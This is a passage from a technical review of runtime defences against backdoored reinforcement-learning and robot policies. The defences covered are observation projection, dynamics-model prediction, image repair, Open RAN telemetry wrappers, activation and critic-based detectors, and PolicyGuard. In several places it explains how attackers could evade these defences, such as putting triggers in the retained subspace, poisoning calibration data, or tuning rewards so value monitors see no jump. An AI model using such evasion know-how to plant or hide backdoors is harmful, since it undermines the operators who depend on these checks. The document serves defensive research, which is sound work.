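Calibration took 0.93 hours, compared with several days for Vyas and colleagues, which is consistent with using a much smaller set of clean episodes. Projection made play between five and six times slower while the agent was running, with a thousand episodes taking 1.29 hours instead of 13.75 minutes.

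### Replacing an observation with a prediction

Another way to clean an observation is to work out what it should have been. A robot's next position depends on its current position and what it does, so a sudden jump in a sensor reading may be a trigger. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, train a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next observation from the last observation and action. The procedure has four steps:

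1. Run the backdoored policy in a clean environment and record about 50,000 transitions, occasionally adding noise to the actions for variety.
2. Train the dynamics model on these transitions.
3. During deployment, predict each new observation and measure its distance from the one that arrives.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, give the policy the prediction. Otherwise, give it the real observation.

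Unlike projection, this method leaves most clean observations unchanged. It also works without assuming which directions the trigger uses, as long as the trigger causes a large enough jump.

A prediction can be close to the real observation and still lead the policy to choose the wrong action, because a small change in a neural network's input sometimes changes its output sharply. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the model both to predict the observation accurately and to produce predictions on which the policy would choose nearly the same action as on the real observation.

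Both versions were tested on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using policies saved after 500,000 and 800,000 training steps. Without an attack, the policies scored 1,523 and 2,994. The attacker inserted the trigger at either one step or two consecutive steps in every 20.

| Policy | Triggered steps in every 20 | Undefended | Model trained on states only | Model trained on states and actions |
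|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 steps | 1 | 1,247 | 1,526 | 1,516 |
| 500,000 steps | 2 | 112 | 113 | 1,341 |
| 800,000 steps | 1 | 998 | 2,214 | 3,113 |
| 800,000 steps | 2 | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |

The second goal made a large difference. For the 500,000-step policy, the model trained only on states predicted them more accurately, with an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.31 for the model also trained on actions. But when the policy acted on the predicted states, its actions were off by an average of 0.35 with the states-only model and 0.08 with the other. Under the two-step attack, the robot kept hopping only with the model trained on both.

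At least 18 of every 20 steps in these runs were clean, so the high scores also suggest that false alarms between triggers did little harm. The average loss of 1.41% given in the abstract combines both policies and both attacks. The 500,000-step policy lost 12% under the two-step attack, while the 800,000-step policy scored slightly above its clean baseline.

#### The drift problem

The results do not cover triggers that last longer than two steps. After the first triggered step, the defence no longer has a trustworthy observation, so it has to base each new prediction on its previous one, and errors build up. If each prediction multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds 0.3, the total error is 0.3 after one step, 0.66 after two and about 5 after eight.

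A long trigger can also make the defence reject genuine observations after the trigger disappears. If the alarm threshold is 4, the defence's prediction error exceeds the threshold after eight steps, so a genuine observation then differs enough from the prediction to be rejected. Under the published rule, the agent could go on acting on predicted observations indefinitely. The patch in TrojDRL often stayed on screen for 20 steps or more, so it would be useful to test this defence on triggers that long.

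Prediction uses information that projection lacks. If a brick vanishes while the ball is at the other end of the screen, a good dynamics model should predict that the brick is still there. However, a missing brick changes only a few pixels, and ordinary errors in predicting a whole screen could easily hide that change. Chen and colleagues expect image observations to be difficult for this reason and suggest comparing the policy's actions on the real and predicted images, but their experiments cover only Hopper.

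Some triggers fit the environment's dynamics from the start. The cross of lava that Ashcraft and Karra used can be present in the first observation, which the algorithm accepts without checking. An opponent who stands still also causes no sudden change in the observations, and may be easier to predict than one who is fighting.

### Newer methods of repair

Recent work on cleaning observations often uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic data through many small corrections. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) reports that such a model moved altered observations closer to the true ones at all three attack strengths tested. Using more correction steps made the agent more robust but slower. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes DMBP, a similar method that has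 been robust to random noise and adversarial perturbations.

These experiments used agents without backdoors and tested defenses against changes that mislead an ordinary policy. A diffusion model could in principle handle a missing-brick trigger better than projection does, because it can learn which combinations are realistic. But it could also leave the hole unfilled, since walls with missing bricks are common in Breakout.

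The closest recent test on backdoored policies comes from robotics. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents.

The defence repairs only the suspicious part of an image. It first checks whether the model's internal uncertainty looks abnormal compared with clean runs. If so, it uses the model's attention to propose small regions, covering at most about 6% of the image, and masks them one at a time. A region counts as the trigger only if masking it brings the uncertainty score back to normal. The defence then fills in that region from its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the policy. If no region passes the test, it switches to a fallback.

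On four sets of simulated tasks, one backdoor attack cut the success rate to zero. With the defence, the robot succeeded in 84.0% to 97.6% of triggered episodes, compared with 92.8% to 99.0% of clean ones. Compressing the whole image or adding random noise to it left the triggered success rate at zero. The detector flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered episodes and none of 2,000 clean ones. On the hardest set it flagged every triggered episode, so the remaining failures there came from poor image repair.

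A physical robot recovered less completely. On each of two tasks, the trigger reduced its successes to 1 in 30 attempts. The defence raised them to 15 on one task and 24 on the other, compared with 17 and 28 for the same backdoored policy without a trigger. *TMT* (2026) also describes "purification" for this kind of robot policy, but its method retrains the policy on paired clean and triggered observations, which a runtime defender cannot do.

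Local repair avoids the main drawback of projection because it changes clean images only when the detector raises a false alarm. It also doesn't require the trigger to lie in unused directions. But Fu and colleagues do not claim recovery when the trigger is inseparable from the objects the robot needs for its task, or when the attacker designs the backdoor around the defence. A missing brick could well be inseparable in this way, since the Breakout agent is trying to hit the bricks.

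## A test on recorded mobile-network telemetry

In July 2026, Uddin and colleagues applied projection to agents that help run mobile networks. These agents observe performance readings instead of game screens. A harder test in the paper is more informative than the headline results, which look perfect.

### Controllers bought from third parties

A traditional base station comes complete from one manufacturer. Open RAN (open radio access network) splits the station into parts that different suppliers can make. A controller collects performance readings from the base stations and sends back instructions in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Applications called xApps make the decisions, and an operator can buy an xApp with a trained agent inside. A dishonest vendor could sell a backdoored agent, and an accomplice could trigger the backdoor by tampering with the readings on their way to the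 controller.

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoored agent but no defence against the backdoor. They ran the agent on Colosseum, a testbed where real radios exchange signals through an emulated radio channel. The agent divided 50 blocks of radio capacity among three classes of user. When the trigger arrived, about 21 seconds into the run, the agent cut one class from around 30 blocks to 3, and that class's download speed fell by 87% on average.

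Uddin and colleagues used recordings from the same testbed, taken from *ColO-RAN* (2021), which describes a network of 7 base stations and 42 users. Each time step has eight readings: the speed, error rate and coding level of the download and upload links, the received signal power, and the download signal-to-noise ratio. The coding level sets how much data the link packs into each transmission. The agent observes the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers, and has two actions, to maintain service or to degrade it.

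### The wrapper and its headline result

The defence is a wrapper between the readings and the unchanged agent. It projects every window onto the 20 directions along which clean windows vary most, and raises an alert if the residual exceeds the 99th percentile of clean residuals. About one clean window in a hundred is therefore expected to trigger a false alert.

Uddin and colleagues tested the wrapper against four families of attack. TrojDRL and BadRL tamper with observations and rewards as the agent collects experience, while SleeperNets and Q-Incept alter the experience after the agent has stored it. Over 80 episodes of 50 steps per condition, projection recovered all the lost return in every family, and the residual separated triggered windows from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00.

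These results follow from where the experiment placed the triggers. Uddin and colleagues started with plausible tampering that lowers speeds and coding levels and raises error rates. They projected this change onto the complement before adding it to a window. The projection removed every part of the change that the defence would have let through, and the wrapper then removed the rest. Full recovery confirms the cancellation P(s + f) = Ps, but it doesn't show where an attacker would put a trigger.

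An attacker who tampers with live readings may be unable to produce such triggers. Consecutive windows share 19 of their 20 time steps, so each new reading also appears in the next 19 windows, moving back one place each time. Suppose a trigger adds 1 to the newest reading and subtracts 1 from the one before it. A reading of 5 must then appear as 6 in one window and as 4 in the next, but the controller has already received it as 6.

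An attacker who cannot rewrite the controller's stored history can add the same pattern to every window only if the pattern shifts all 20 steps of a channel equally. When readings change slowly, such shifts are among the most common variations in clean data, so they probably lie mostly in the safe subspace.

### A penalty in place of real harm

The return is a weak measure of harm in this experiment. Each step's reward is the change in service quality, minus a fixed penalty if the agent chooses to degrade service. Over 50 steps with γ = 0.99, the discount weights sum to 39.5, so a penalty of 0.12 at every step lowers the return by 4.74.

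The penalty accounts for almost all of the drop in return under attack. Clean returns were about 0.17, and most attacked returns were near −4.7. With the penalty set to zero, the attacked return fell only to −0.16. With a penalty of 0.06, it was −2.54, within 0.01 of the value expected from the penalty alone.

The telemetry is recorded, so a bad decision cannot make the network worse, and the penalty represents the damage instead. Uddin and colleagues warn that a single triggered step could lead to lasting degradation, but this cannot be tested on recordings.

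A rule that ignored the readings and always maintained service would also have recovered the full return, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether projection keeps the details an agent needs. Breakout is a harder test of this because an agent that cannot see the ball soon loses.

### Triggers in the channels the agent relies on

In the harder test, Uddin and colleagues added the whole change to the window, including the part in the safe subspace. Attackers have good reason to use such triggers, since Lacava and colleagues found that their more effective attack worked about 91% of the time whether the trigger used readings within the normal range or impossible ones.

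Uddin and colleagues measure how much of a trigger lies outside the safe subspace by dividing the length of its part in the complement by its total length. They call this ratio the "energy fraction", although energy usually means squared length. In the earlier two-number example, the trigger (0, 10) has a part of length 8 in the complement and a part of length 6 in the safe subspace. Its energy fraction is therefore 80%, although the complement contains 64% of its squared length. Projection leaves the part in the safe subspace, which is 60% as long as the original trigger.

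The table gives the reported shares by length and the recovery from projection. The two middle columns follow from the reported shares by Pythagoras's theorem.

| Attack | Share outside, by length | Share outside, by squared length | Length surviving projection | Return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 13% | 93% | 0.0% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 20% | 89% | 0.1% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 45% | 74% | 22.1% |
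| BadRL | 98.5% | 97% | 17% | 100% |

In the SleeperNets row, about three quarters of the trigger's length remains after projection. The definition of the 67.4% figure matters because a reader who takes it to mean that projection removes two thirds of the trigger would expect much better recovery.

Uddin and colleagues conclude that this share is the only predictor of recovery. Four attacks are too few to establish that, and the share does not account for the trigger's size. If 17% of the length survives, the agent receives 1.7 units of a trigger of length 10 but 17 units of a trigger of length 100.

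BadRL was also the weakest attack in this test, lowering the return only to −2.21, about half as far as the others. Its agent therefore probably chose the harmful action in only about half of the steps even without a defence, and such a weak backdoor may be easier to suppress. The paper also states that all four families use the same tampering, which is hard to reconcile with shares that range from 36.0% to 98.5%.

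The residual alarm also failed. Its AUROC fell to 0.53 for TrojDRL, 0.52 for Q-Incept and 0.62 for SleeperNets. Even TrojDRL's trigger has about a third of its length outside the subspace, but this doesn't necessarily raise the residual, because tampering can also cancel part of the residual that a clean window already has. For example, halving every reading's distance from its average also halves the residual. TrojDRL's triggered windows did have a lower average residual than clean ones, so they looked more normal on average.

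### Cleaning with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Uddin and colleagues trained one only on clean windows, compressing each window's 160 numbers to 24. Unlike projection, an autoencoder can learn which combinations of readings occur in clean data. In the two-brick wall example, it could learn that a hole never appears above an intact brick, and turn that trigger into one of the ordinary walls.

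The autoencoder recovered 100% of the lost return for TrojDRL, 96.0% for Q-Incept and 94.7% for SleeperNets, the attacks whose triggers projection had failed to neutralize. It also recovered 100% for BadRL. Projecting the reconstructed windows made little difference, raising recovery to 96.9% for SleeperNets and lowering it to 93.8% for Q-Incept.

Cleaning the observations can therefore work where projection fails, at least when the right action is always to maintain service. An autoencoder that replaced every abnormal window with a generic healthy one would score just as well in this test, but on a live network it could hide a real fault from the controller. Speeds also fall and error rates rise when a phone moves behind a building, and a useful controller has to react to that. A test with genuine faults and no trigger would show whether the autoencoder preserves them.

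### Contaminated and scarce calibration data

Every version of this defence depends on clean data. To test what happens without it, Uddin and colleagues fitted the projection to data in which 10% of the windows contained the trigger.

Contamination can put a trigger in the safe subspace, because adding the trigger to only some samples creates variance along its direction. If a tenth of the samples contain a fixed trigger of length t, the variance along that direction rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × t². In the two-number example, clean data have a variance of 25 along the direction the defender keeps and 0.25 along the other. A trigger of length 10 in the discarded direction raises the variance there from 0.25 to 9.25, so the defender still discards it. A trigger of length 17 raises it to about 26, so the defender keeps the trigger's direction and discards the useful one.

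The BadRL result fits this account. Against the full tampering, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% with clean calibration data to zero with contaminated data. Recovery stayed at zero for TrojDRL and changed little for SleeperNets, from 7.5% to 6.7%. However, it rose from zero to 33.0% for Q-Incept, which the paper does not explain.

The 7.5% for SleeperNets also conflicts with the 22.1% that the paper reports elsewhere for what appears to be the same test. The difference is unexplained, so neither figure is a precise estimate of partial recovery.

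For triggers confined to the complement, recovery stayed at 100% despite the contamination. This is odd because the clean and contaminated subspaces were about 79 degrees apart on average, farther than the roughly 72 degrees expected for two unrelated 20-dimensional subspaces of a 160-dimensional space. At 79 degrees, projection keeps roughly a fifth of the length of an ordinary clean signal, so the agent achieved full recovery while receiving something close to the average window. This is further evidence that the task is very easy for the agent.

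The claim that eight samples are enough has a similar weakness. The paper defines the sample size as a number of windows, but describes the smallest case as eight "states" in one place and eight "episodes" in others. Eight episodes of 50 steps would give 400 windows, enough to find 20 directions, but eight windows can differ from their average along at most seven. In a separate test, the return was stable only when the defender kept about ten or more directions.

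Even if recovery still worked with only eight windows, the alarm would be useless. All eight would lie in the subspace fitted to them, so their residuals would be zero, making the threshold zero too. Almost every new clean window would then raise an alert. The paper's small-sample results cover recovery but not the alarm.

### A classifier that has seen the trigger

Uddin and colleagues also trained a small neural network to tell clean windows from triggered ones. Its inputs include ratios between channels, summary statistics and checks on whether the readings are physically consistent. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all four attacks, including the three that the residual largely missed.

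A classifier of this kind learns from labelled examples of both classes, but a defender who does not know the trigger has no triggered examples. The evaluation held out whole episodes so that neighbouring windows could not appear in both training and test data, but the held-out episodes contained the same kind of tampering as the training episodes. The perfect score therefore shows that the windows contain enough information to reveal the trigger, but not that a defender without triggered examples could find it.

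Training on some triggers and testing on others would be a fairer evaluation. The autoencoder could also be used to detect triggers without any triggered examples, by flagging windows it reconstructs badly as suspicious. Uddin and colleagues do not report how well this would work.

### From recordings to a live network

The recordings came from real radios and working network software, but not from an operator's network. They also cover a narrow range of conditions. Colosseum's *SCOPE Scenarios* lists five versions of the simulated Rome city centre, with different distances and speeds of movement. Uddin and colleagues used only the one with stationary phones at medium distance. A defence calibrated on those readings could flag ordinary movement as an attack.

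The backdoors may also be unusually easy to plant in this setting. Lacava and colleagues used recordings from the same source, but their version of TrojDRL succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 100% for Uddin and colleagues. Lacava and colleagues used an agent with 21 actions instead of two and poisoned at most a quarter of its training observations, while Uddin and colleagues put the trigger in about half of the training episodes. Either difference could explain the gap. An agent with a realistic set of actions would better test both the attack and the defence.

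No live trial of a runtime backdoor defence for mobile-network agents appears to have been published by early December 2026. Uddin and colleagues list deployment on a live controller as future work. In Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues protected a backdoored base-station controller, but only in a simulator, where each intervention took about 26 milliseconds.

Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) ran the closest trial on working controller software, described in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*. They connected a real controller platform to a commercial network emulator and tampered with the readings as they arrived, multiplying their averages and variability by 1.2 to 1.5. A neural network that examined ten successive records at a time caught 98.0% to 99.4% of the tampered records and flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of the clean ones.

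The trial did not include a backdoored agent. The checked readings went to a decision tree that looks for attacks on the network. The detector also learned from recordings with the same kind of tampering added, an advantage that a defender facing an unknown trigger would not have. A backdoor trigger could also be much smaller than a 20% change.

The trial does provide good evidence that the checks run well within the controller's one-second cycle. With message inspection included, they delayed the readings by an average of 7 milliseconds for 50 phones and 77 milliseconds for 500. Alimohammadi and colleagues let applications that need faster data read the unchecked reports directly, so a backdoored agent in one of those applications would be unprotected.

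## Experiments on the agent's activations and value estimates

A trigger such as a missing brick or a cross of lava can look ordinary in the observation, and projection left the missing brick unchanged. But the trigger changes how the agent plays, so the backdoored network must respond to it differently than to ordinary input. A defender with white-box access can look for that difference in the network's activations or the critic's value estimates.

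### How an ordinary scene can cause unusual activity

In the two-brick wall example, the trigger (0, 1) is a hole above an intact brick, which never occurs in clean play. Suppose a neuron subtracts the upper value from the lower one and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs 1 for the trigger and 0 for every other wall, so it is never active in clean play, even though each brick in the trigger looks normal by itself. Backdoor training favours neurons like this because the attacker's rewards depend on telling the trigger apart from similar scenes.

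Chen and colleagues found evidence of such neurons while building BIRD. Largely the same neurons responded most strongly to the true trigger and to BIRD's reconstruction of it. Retraining worked much better when 10 to 30 of these neurons were reset first. In one team combat game, the retrained agents won 90.7% of triggered games with the reset and 6.7% without it.

A trigger does not have to push any neuron outside its normal range. The same activity that turns an agent left around a wall could also turn it left into lava. Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering on a TrojDRL agent, and it did not find the backdoor. The method comes from image classification and assumes that a backdoored network produces the target output through different activations when the trigger is present. An agent moves left in many different situations even without a trigger, which may be why the method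 failed.

### The lava-world experiment

Vyas and colleagues studied activations in a version of the grid world that Ashcraft and Karra used. The agent must pass through a gap in a wall of lava to reach a goal square. The positions of the wall, the gap and a separate row of three lava squares vary randomly between episodes. The agent observes only the area up to seven squares ahead and three to either side.

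The trigger appears when the row of three squares lines up with the wall to form a cross. During training, walking into this cross earned a reward like the one for reaching the goal. The cross is made entirely of lava squares, which the agent encounters in every episode.

Vyas and colleagues trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames each. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 trigger-free episodes.

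They then recorded 256 neurons of the actor network in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger in view, which gave 3,682 and 3,219 samples. The goal is a sensible comparison because the backdoored agent has learned to walk towards both. Many neurons responded differently to the two, and some responded much more strongly to the trigger, so the network was not treating the cross as just another goal.

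Many of the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a Mann-Whitney test on each neuron. The test checks whether the neuron's AUROC for separating triggered samples from goal samples differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

With this much data, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the samples were independent, an AUROC of 0.514 would be significant. A neuron can therefore be significant but nearly useless to a detector, and the paper's appendix includes significant neurons whose two distributions barely differ. Testing 256 neurons would also produce about 13 significant results by chance, and the paper describes no correction for this.

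More importantly, the paper does not compare these activations with the clean agent's. A lava cross and a goal square are different images, so a network without a backdoor would probably respond to them differently too. Showing the same scenes to the clean agent would reveal how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

### Counting neurons outside their normal range

The detector that Vyas and colleagues built learns only from clean episodes:

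1. Run the agent for 10,000 episodes without triggers and record the activations of 64 neurons.
2. For each neuron, find a low and a high quantile, such as the values that 2% and 98% of its clean activations fall below.
3. During deployment, count the activations that fall outside their neuron's range.
4. Flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

The table applies this to one ordinary step and one triggered step, using five neurons and invented numbers. An asterisk marks activations outside the clean range.

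| Neuron | 2% quantile | 98% quantile | Ordinary step | Triggered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4* |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7* | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.1* |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.8* |

The count is 1 for the ordinary step and 3 for the triggered one, so a threshold of 2 flags only the triggered step.

With the 2% and 98% quantiles as limits, 4% of clean activations fall outside the range, or about 2.6 of 64 neurons on an average step. The defender cannot work out the false-positive rate from this average, because neurons do not vary independently. An unusual but harmless layout may push many of them out of range together. The defender therefore has to measure the rate on additional clean episodes.

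Vyas and colleagues tested 720 settings, pairing each of three low quantiles with each of three high ones and trying 80 thresholds per pair. The best setting used the 2% and 98% quantiles. It detected 92% of triggered episodes and flagged 3% of clean ones, with an F1 score of 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct.

### Weighing the 92% result

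The F1 score is consistent with the other two figures if the test used equal numbers of triggered and clean episodes. Precision is then 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.03), or about 97%, which gives an F1 of 0.94. F1 would be lower in a deployment where triggers are rare.

Choosing the setting with the best F1 requires triggered episodes, which the defender does not have. This choice probably inflated the result only slightly, because most of the nine quantile pairs had an AUROC above 0.95, so a defender who picked a pair at random would usually have done nearly as well. The defender could then use clean episodes alone to set the threshold for an acceptable false-positive rate.

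The paper gives its best AUROC as 0.96 in the introduction but 0.98 in the results. It also describes a detector that uses 64 neurons, but explains the largest threshold, 80, by referring to a network of 256 neurons. Since 64 neurons can't produce a count above 64 in a single step, the detector either used more neurons or added up the counts over several steps.

In deployment, an accumulating count would raise more false alarms in long episodes than in short ones, since a clean episode with 20 recorded steps would reach about 51 on average. It could also raise the alarm too late. If each sample represents one step with the trigger in view, the agent had the cross in view for only about three steps per episode. Vyas and colleagues do not report when the alarms occurred and did not test whether a fallback could keep the agent out of the lava.

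The evidence also comes from one backdoored agent and one trigger design in one environment. Vyas and colleagues did not test the detector in Breakout, so the paper does not show whether activations would reveal the missing brick.

### Activations on unfamiliar tasks

No one appears to have published a direct follow-up for game or control policies by early December 2026. The newest activation detector, *TMT* (October 2026), monitors robots that learn from demonstrations. It addresses whether a detector can tell a trigger from a harmless situation missing from its clean data, a question the lava-world test did not cover.

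The robot's network turns images and instructions into vectors called tokens, which pass through a series of layers. One branch of TMT learns what the incoming tokens look like in clean runs. A second branch learns to predict how a layer changes the tokens and treats a large prediction error as suspicious. Either branch can raise an alarm.

The main test used ten simulated tasks and three backdoors. BadVLA makes the robot fail its task, GoBA redirects it to another goal, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. The table compares detectors fitted on clean runs of all the tasks with detectors fitted on three tasks and tested on others. Deep SVDD, a simpler method, measures how far the activations are from the centre of activations from clean runs. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, both calculated per run.

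| Backdoor | TMT, familiar tasks | TMT, new tasks | Deep SVDD, familiar tasks | Deep SVDD, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100%, 1.6% | 100%, 0.6% | 33.4%, 3.6% | 0%, 43.7% |
| GoBA | 95.4%, 0.6% | 83.4%, 8.6% | 61.8%, 4.0% | 42.9%, 42.9% |
| DropVLA | 100%, 1.3% | 73.6%, 0% | 56.9%, 8.1% | 20.0%, 16.8% |

Deep SVDD's two GoBA figures for new tasks are both exactly three sevenths, which is what they would be if it flagged every run of three of the seven tasks, with or without a trigger. The quantile detector could have the same weakness, because it also treats any activity missing from the clean data as suspicious.

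TMT works much better on new tasks, but to choose which layer its second branch monitors, it needs a triggered run that the first branch has already flagged. On new tasks with the DropVLA backdoor, the first branch alone detected only 15.2% of triggered runs, and the second accounted for the full 73.6%. A defender who had not yet caught an attack would therefore have much weaker protection.

On new tasks, the alarm came an average of zero decisions after the trigger appeared for BadVLA and 5.7 decisions after it for DropVLA. Each decision can cover several robot movements, so a robot could drop what it was holding before the alarm.

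In a test on a physical robot arm, with 30 runs on each of two new tasks, TMT also detected every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. But a simple detector that used only the robot's physical state did equally well, so this test does not show that activations were necessary.

### What a critic could reveal

A critic gives the defender a prediction to check against what happens next. The usual check is the *temporal-difference error*:

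δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, s the previous state and s′ the new one. If the critic is accurate, δ averages about zero in clean play. A trigger could disturb it by making the value estimate jump when it appears, or by causing a loss that the critic did not predict.

The lava world can show both effects. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar world from TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoored models. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T for reaching the goal at step t, where T is the maximum number of steps, and 0 for everything else. When the cross appears during training, the attacker gives the agent this reward for stepping into the cross and 0 for reaching the goal.

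Suppose T = 100, γ = 0.99, and the agent at step 10 is ten moves from the goal. It would arrive at step 20 and earn 0.82, so an accurate critic gives a value of 0.749. After an ordinary move, the value would rise to 0.757 and δ would be zero. Suppose instead that a cross comes into view at step 11, two moves away. The critic has learned from the false rewards and gives a value of 0.874, so δ is 0.99 × 0.874 − 0.749, or 0.116.

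This jump is upward, as if the agent's situation had improved, so a defender watching for falling values would miss it. Even a defender watching for jumps in both directions might find it hard to interpret, because values also jump in clean play, for example when the agent first finds the gap in the wall. A value of 0.874 is normal in itself, since the agent often comes that close to the goal.

Two moves later, the agent steps into the lava and receives a reward of 0 instead of the predicted 0.883. δ falls to −0.883, but by then the episode is over. This check could help more when damage builds up slowly, but only if the environment reports true rewards during deployment.

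An attacker can also remove the initial jump in value by setting the lava's reward to about 0.76 instead of 0.883, which would keep the value at 0.757 when the cross appears. The agent would still choose the lava, because the goal gives no reward while the trigger is active.

Checking each action's advantage has the same weakness. If all actions lead to the same later rewards, a critic trained on TrojDRL's rewards values the target action two points higher than the others on a patched step, so the attacker's chosen action would pass the check.

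BIRD uses the false values to detect backdoors before deployment. It searches for a change to the observations that raises the critic's estimates, then tests how the agent performs with that change. If the agent's true reward collapses, BIRD classifies the policy as backdoored. Chen and colleagues tested it on five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine settings. The F1 score was 1.00 in the team combat game but 0.67 in a two-player humanoid game.

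These results suggest that a poisoned critic often assigns high values to triggered states. However, the attacker may supply no critic or, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, attach a clean one to hide the backdoor.

A defender could instead train a new critic on the returns from clean episodes, without changing the policy, so that the attacker's rewards would not affect the critic. But the policy avoids lava in clean episodes, so the new critic would be trained on few examples of the agent walking into it. Its estimates could therefore be least reliable in those cases, which are the ones where the defender most needs them.

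### Scanning a policy through its sensitivities

In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of a backdoor in how a policy evaluates clean observations. Their method computes the *Jacobian*, a table of how much the action scores and the value estimate change when each input changes slightly. Vyas and colleagues describe the method as measuring the sensitivity of advantage estimates.

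Suppose that raising one input by 0.1 makes a nearby square look slightly more like lava. If a clean agent's value estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the sensitivity is −0.5. If a backdoored agent's estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.62, the sensitivity is +0.2. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the backdoored agent's sensitivities contained no negative values to discourage it from entering the lava, even though no trigger was present.

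Acharya and colleagues collected the Jacobians over a set of clean states and measured how evenly the policy spread its probability over the actions. They then trained a neural network to tell backdoored agents from clean ones, using agents whose status they knew.

The classifier's AUROC was 99% on a TrojAI benchmark where the trigger rescales or shifts all the numbers in the observation. It reached 98% without adjustment on a second benchmark, where the trigger is a cross of lava. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on one trigger design. But the TrojAI team built both sets of agents in similar lava worlds and planted the backdoors by altering rewards in much the same way, so the result may not carry over to Breakout or a physical robot.

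Building the classifier also requires many backdoored and clean agents. Vyas and colleagues report that the TrojAI challenge provided 300 agents and argue that most users lack the resources to train that many. A user with only one downloaded policy would need someone else to build the classifier.

The scan produces one label for the whole policy and cannot detect when a trigger appears. One could compute a Jacobian at every step, but Acharya and colleagues trained their classifier to label policies, and its accuracy on single steps is unknown.

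### Value estimates during deployment

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have tested a value-based detector step by step on a running backdoored agent. In their review of earlier defences, Guo and Huang criticize BIRD for needing the value network. They identify SHINE (2024) as the only earlier defence that worked during testing against both altered observations and triggers from an opponent's behaviour, but SHINE needs the complete episode before it can find the triggered steps.

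A useful test would record the critic's estimates before and after each trigger and compare the changes with those in clean play. It would include critics trained on the attacker's rewards, clean critics, and critics trained by the defender. It would also check whether the alarm came early enough for a fallback to prevent the loss.

Guo and Huang's detector, PolicyGuard, does not use the supplied critic. It learns from clean episodes to predict the final reward, and raises an alarm when its uncertainty is high rather than when the predicted reward falls.

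## Experiments on trajectory uncertainty and planning

Guo and Huang designed PolicyGuard to use only observations and actions while the agent is running. It scores each new step by how unfamiliar the step is compared with the clean episodes it learned from.

### Gaussian processes and posterior variance

A *Gaussian process* predicts a number from examples and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that sets how similar the outputs for two inputs should be. PolicyGuard's kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as d grows.

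The uncertainty that remains after fitting is the *posterior variance*. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, give the standard formula:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k_x.

Here k_x lists the kernel values between x and each training input, K holds the values for every pair of training inputs, and σₙ² is the variance of the noise in the training outputs. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. With ℓ = 1 and a single noise-free example, the variance at distance d from the example is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0.01 at d = 0.1, 0.63 at d = 1, and almost exactly 1 at d = 3.

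The training rewards do not appear in the formula, although they affect the kernel during fitting. A poisoned critic may assign a high value to a triggered state, but PolicyGuard can still flag that state if no similar state occurred in clean play.

### Scoring a step before the episode ends

Distances between raw screens mean little, so PolicyGuard converts each step into a short vector. It reuses a model from *EDGE*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, that was built to find which steps of an episode matter most to the final reward. A recurrent network produces a vector for each step that also encodes the steps before it, and a smaller network turns the last vector into a summary of the episode. One kernel compares steps, another compares episodes, and the model adds their outputs.

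The exact variance formula would require a matrix with a row for every training step, or up to 4 million rows. The model instead learns a few hundred representative *inducing points* and measures new steps against those. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent in a clean environment for 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, recording observations, actions and the final reward.
2. Fit the encoder, kernels and inducing points so that the model predicts the final reward.
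3. At step t of a live episode, join the observed history to everything after step t in a stored clean episode. Repeat this with other stored episodes.
4. Compute the posterior variance at step t in each spliced episode.
5. Discard the lowest and highest quarters of these variances and average the rest. A high average makes the step suspicious.

If eight splices give variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.40, the score is the average of the middle four, 0.05. The ordinary average would be 0.09, mostly because of the 0.40 from one badly matched future.

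Splicing is necessary because the model requires a complete episode. At step 50 of a Breakout game, the detector would use the 50 real steps followed by steps 51 to 200 of an old game, so the ball may jump across the screen at the join. The recurrent network processes steps in order, so the old game's steps can't change the vector for step 50. They affect the score only through the episode summary.

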